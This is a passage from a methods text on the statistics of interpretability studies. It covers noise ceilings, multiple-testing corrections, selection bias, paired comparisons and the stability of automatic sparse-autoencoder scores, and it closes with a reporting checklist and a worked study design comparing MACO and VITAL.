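Researchers who want to judge individual units need enough answers about each one. Too few answers also limit how well any automatic score can agree with people. Let x be a unit's true accuracy, y its measured accuracy and z an automatic score. If the error in y is unrelated to x and z, it adds to the variance of y without changing how y varies with z, so:

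corr(z, y) = corr(z, x) · √( Var(x)/Var(y) )

Since corr(z, x) can't exceed 1, the maximum correlation is √(true variance/total variance). With 30 answers per unit, the total variance of the measured accuracies is 0.0225 + 0.1375/30 = 0.0271, so the maximum is √(0.0225/0.0271) = 0.91. With three answers, it is only 0.57. An automatic score that correlates at 0.55 would therefore be mediocre with 30 answers per unit but close to the maximum with three.

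If the true standard deviation were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the ceiling with 30 answers would be 0.82. That matches the ceiling reported for the Machine Interpretability Score, so real units may vary less than those in this example.

The true variance is unknown in practice, but a researcher can estimate the ceiling by randomly splitting each unit's answers in half and correlating the two sets of averages. If the correlation is r, the share of true variance in the full data is 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that share. In the example, r would be 0.71, which again gives a ceiling of 0.91.

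### Testing thousands of units

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a network's 10,000 units people can interpret at all. In a forced-choice task with 30 independent trials, someone who guesses has a 4.9% chance of getting 20 or more right, so 20 correct answers are significant at the usual 0.05 level. But if none of the units were interpretable, about 490 would still reach that score by chance.

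The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.000005, which requires at least 27 correct answers out of 30. This limits the chance of any false positives to 5%, but if people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, they would get 27 or more right only 12% of the time.

For a survey of units, a few mistakes are usually acceptable if they make up a small share of the results. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level, such as 5%. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/N, where N is the number of tests. For five units:

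| Correct answers out of 30 | p-value | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.021 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The third row is the last one with a p-value under its threshold, so the top three units pass. Bonferroni would use a threshold of 0.01 for every row, so only two units would pass.

The gain is much larger with many units. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 units have a true accuracy of 80% and the rest are at chance. The procedure would then require about 21 correct answers and find 94% of the interpretable units, along with roughly 43 false positives. The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

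A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every test the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for all pairwise comparisons, not just the ones a user might want to report. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks, which makes 36 pairs, and corrected with Holm's method. This method compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on. It is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false positives.

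Correcting for multiple tests cannot compensate for using the wrong chance level. If the chance level for every unit were the 60% from ResNet-50's control experiment, a single unit would need 23 correct answers out of 30 instead of 20 to score significantly above chance, even before that correction.

### Selection

The score of a unit picked for looking clear is usually too high, as is the highest of many noisy neural responses. The best estimate of the unit's true accuracy lies between its measured accuracy and the average of all units. With three answers per unit, only 33% of the variance in measured accuracy reflects real differences between units. If the average is 80%, a unit with three correct answers out of three therefore has an expected accuracy of about 0.80 + 0.33 × 0.20 = 87%, not 100%. Researchers who pick the best-looking units for a figure should measure them again with new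 participants and images before reporting their scores.

Automatic exclusion rules can also change which units are in the sample. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring exactly ten activating examples removed 51% of one language model's sparse-autoencoder features. In a vision model, a similar rule would remove features that respond to rare things, so the average would describe only features that respond to common things.

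Using the same images to build and test an explanation creates another bias. Suppose a researcher writes 20 descriptions of channel 212, all useless, and tests each on the same 20 forced-choice trials. If their results are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one description gets 14 or more trials right. She might report that description as 70% accurate, but on new photographs it would be right about half the time. The same bias arises when someone tries many random seeds or regularisers and displays the result that best fits the top photographs.

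The remedy is to set aside test images before making any choices. In the nine-network study, the test photographs came from just below the reference photographs in each unit's ranking, so no photograph was used as both. The researcher should also avoid giving the test photographs to the generator, since testing VITAL on its own reference images would give it an unfair advantage.

### Pairing and intervals

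When a researcher compares two visualisation methods, she should test both on the same units. Otherwise, one method might score higher only because its units were easier. For n units with K answers per method, the standard error of the difference is:

√( (2V(1 − r) + 2W/K)/n )

Here r is the correlation between the units' true accuracies under the two methods. If r is 0.6, with 240 units and five answers per method, the standard error is 0.017, compared with 0.020 for two separate samples of 240 units. Miller calls this a free reduction in error because it needs no extra answers.

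Paired comparisons require checking that the same units appear in every condition. When Zimmermann and colleagues compared easy and difficult test photographs, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty because of an oversight. They repeated the analysis with those 63, and accuracy still fell sharply as difficulty increased.

Researchers should report the size of a difference with an interval, not only whether it is statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues chose their sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. In their pilot, two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The analysis gave a sample size of 86 units per network, but they used 84 so that the answers would divide evenly among 63 participants.

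They considered a difference of 10 points practically relevant, and the study was well designed to detect one. But with that standard deviation, the 95% interval for the difference between two networks is about ±4.5 points. Two networks with the same measured accuracy could therefore differ in true accuracy by several points, and a non-significant result doesn't show that they are equal.

### Choices made by the researcher

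Automatic scores also depend on which examples the researcher draws and which model judges them. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these choices matter, using sparse autoencoders from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, but no vision models. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another scored the description by trying to predict the feature's activations from it.

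They changed one choice at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation. A high value is good here because it means most of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features. The table shows two of their four scores, with Pythia's value before Apertus's. Simulation measures how well the judge predicts each token's activation, and detection measures how well the judge tells activating snippets of text from others.

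| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 |
| The model writing the descriptions | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 |
| The wording of the descriptions | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 |

A feature's simulation score from one random draw is therefore almost useless for predicting its score on the next. By the noise ceiling formula, no measure could correlate with Pythia's single-draw detection scores at more than about √0.18 = 0.42.

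For all four scores and both models, these choices together accounted for more variance than the design of the sparse autoencoder. For the simulation score on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect different procedures rather than better autoencoders.

Random draws change the scores of individual features, but much of that noise cancels out in an average over 250 features. The draws therefore matter more when choosing the ten clearest features than when comparing two autoencoders' averages. Using a different collection of texts can also shift the average. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections, a difference that could easily exceed a real one between autoencoders.

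The percentages are approximate, since each condition had only 100 to 267 features and the researchers used one judge and one layer per model. They may also differ for vision models, but the recommended check would work there too. It involves repeating the evaluation with new random draws and confirming that the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and that the lists of highest-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. For the Machine Interpretability Score, a researcher could draw new photographs, then replace DreamSim with another similarity measure.

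### A reporting checklist

The checklist by van der Ben and colleagues covers the dataset, the selection of examples, the number of random draws, the model that writes the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. Experiments with images and human participants need a longer one:

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Units | The network and layers, how the researcher chose the units, and how many she excluded and why |
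| Activation | Whether a(x) is the mean or the maximum over positions |
| Photographs | The dataset, the activation ranks of reference and test photographs, and any overlap between them |
| Generated images | The method, its settings, the number of seeds, and how the researcher chose which images to show |
| Heatmaps | The method, the replacement for hidden pixels, and a baseline that allows for centre bias |
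| Judges | The number of people and the rules for excluding them, or the exact model and prompt |
| Sample sizes | The number of units, images per unit, answers per image and answers per person |
| Baselines | The score with no references, with another unit's references, or with an untrained network |
| Result | The difference and its interval, and which level the bootstrap resampled |
| Tests | Every comparison the researcher ran, and the correction she used |
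| Stability | How much the result changes with new seeds, photographs or judges |

### A complete design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether MACO or VITAL is better at helping people predict the hidden units of ResNet-50. She decides that a difference of five percentage points would matter in practice. She could run the study as follows:

1. Write down the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the analysis before collecting any data.
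2. Divide the photographs randomly into one half for making explanations and another for testing them.
3. Draw 260 units at random from the chosen layers. Use 20 to choose settings for both methods, then set them aside.
4. For each of the other 240 units, make five images with each method from five different seeds, using only the first half of the photographs. Keep every image, including the ugly ones.
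5. From the second half, choose five pairs of test photographs per unit. In each pair, one photograph comes from the top 1% of the unit's activations and the other from the middle half.
6. Recruit 80 people for 45 trials each. Each person sees 15 trials with MACO images, 15 with VITAL images and 15 with a generated image of a different unit from the same layer. Nobody sees a unit twice, and each test pair gets one answer in each condition.
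7. For each unit, subtract its accuracy with MACO from its accuracy with VITAL. Average the differences and resample the units 10,000 times to get the interval.
8. Check the result with a mixed model that includes people, units and test pairs. Treat differences between layers as secondary results, and control their false discovery rate.

This takes 3,600 answers. Each person sees both methods equally often, so differences in skill mostly cancel out. Under the assumptions above, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the study has an 82% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

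The 95% interval would be about ±3.4 points. If VITAL scored six points higher, the interval would run from 2.6 to 9.4, so VITAL would be better, but perhaps by less than the five points that matter. If it scored one point higher, the interval would rule out a five-point advantage for either method. If it scored three points higher, the interval would include both no difference and a five-point advantage, and the researcher would need to test more units. If both methods scored 80% and images of the wrong units also scored 80%, participants probably answered from the test photographs alone, and the study would be a poor test of either method.
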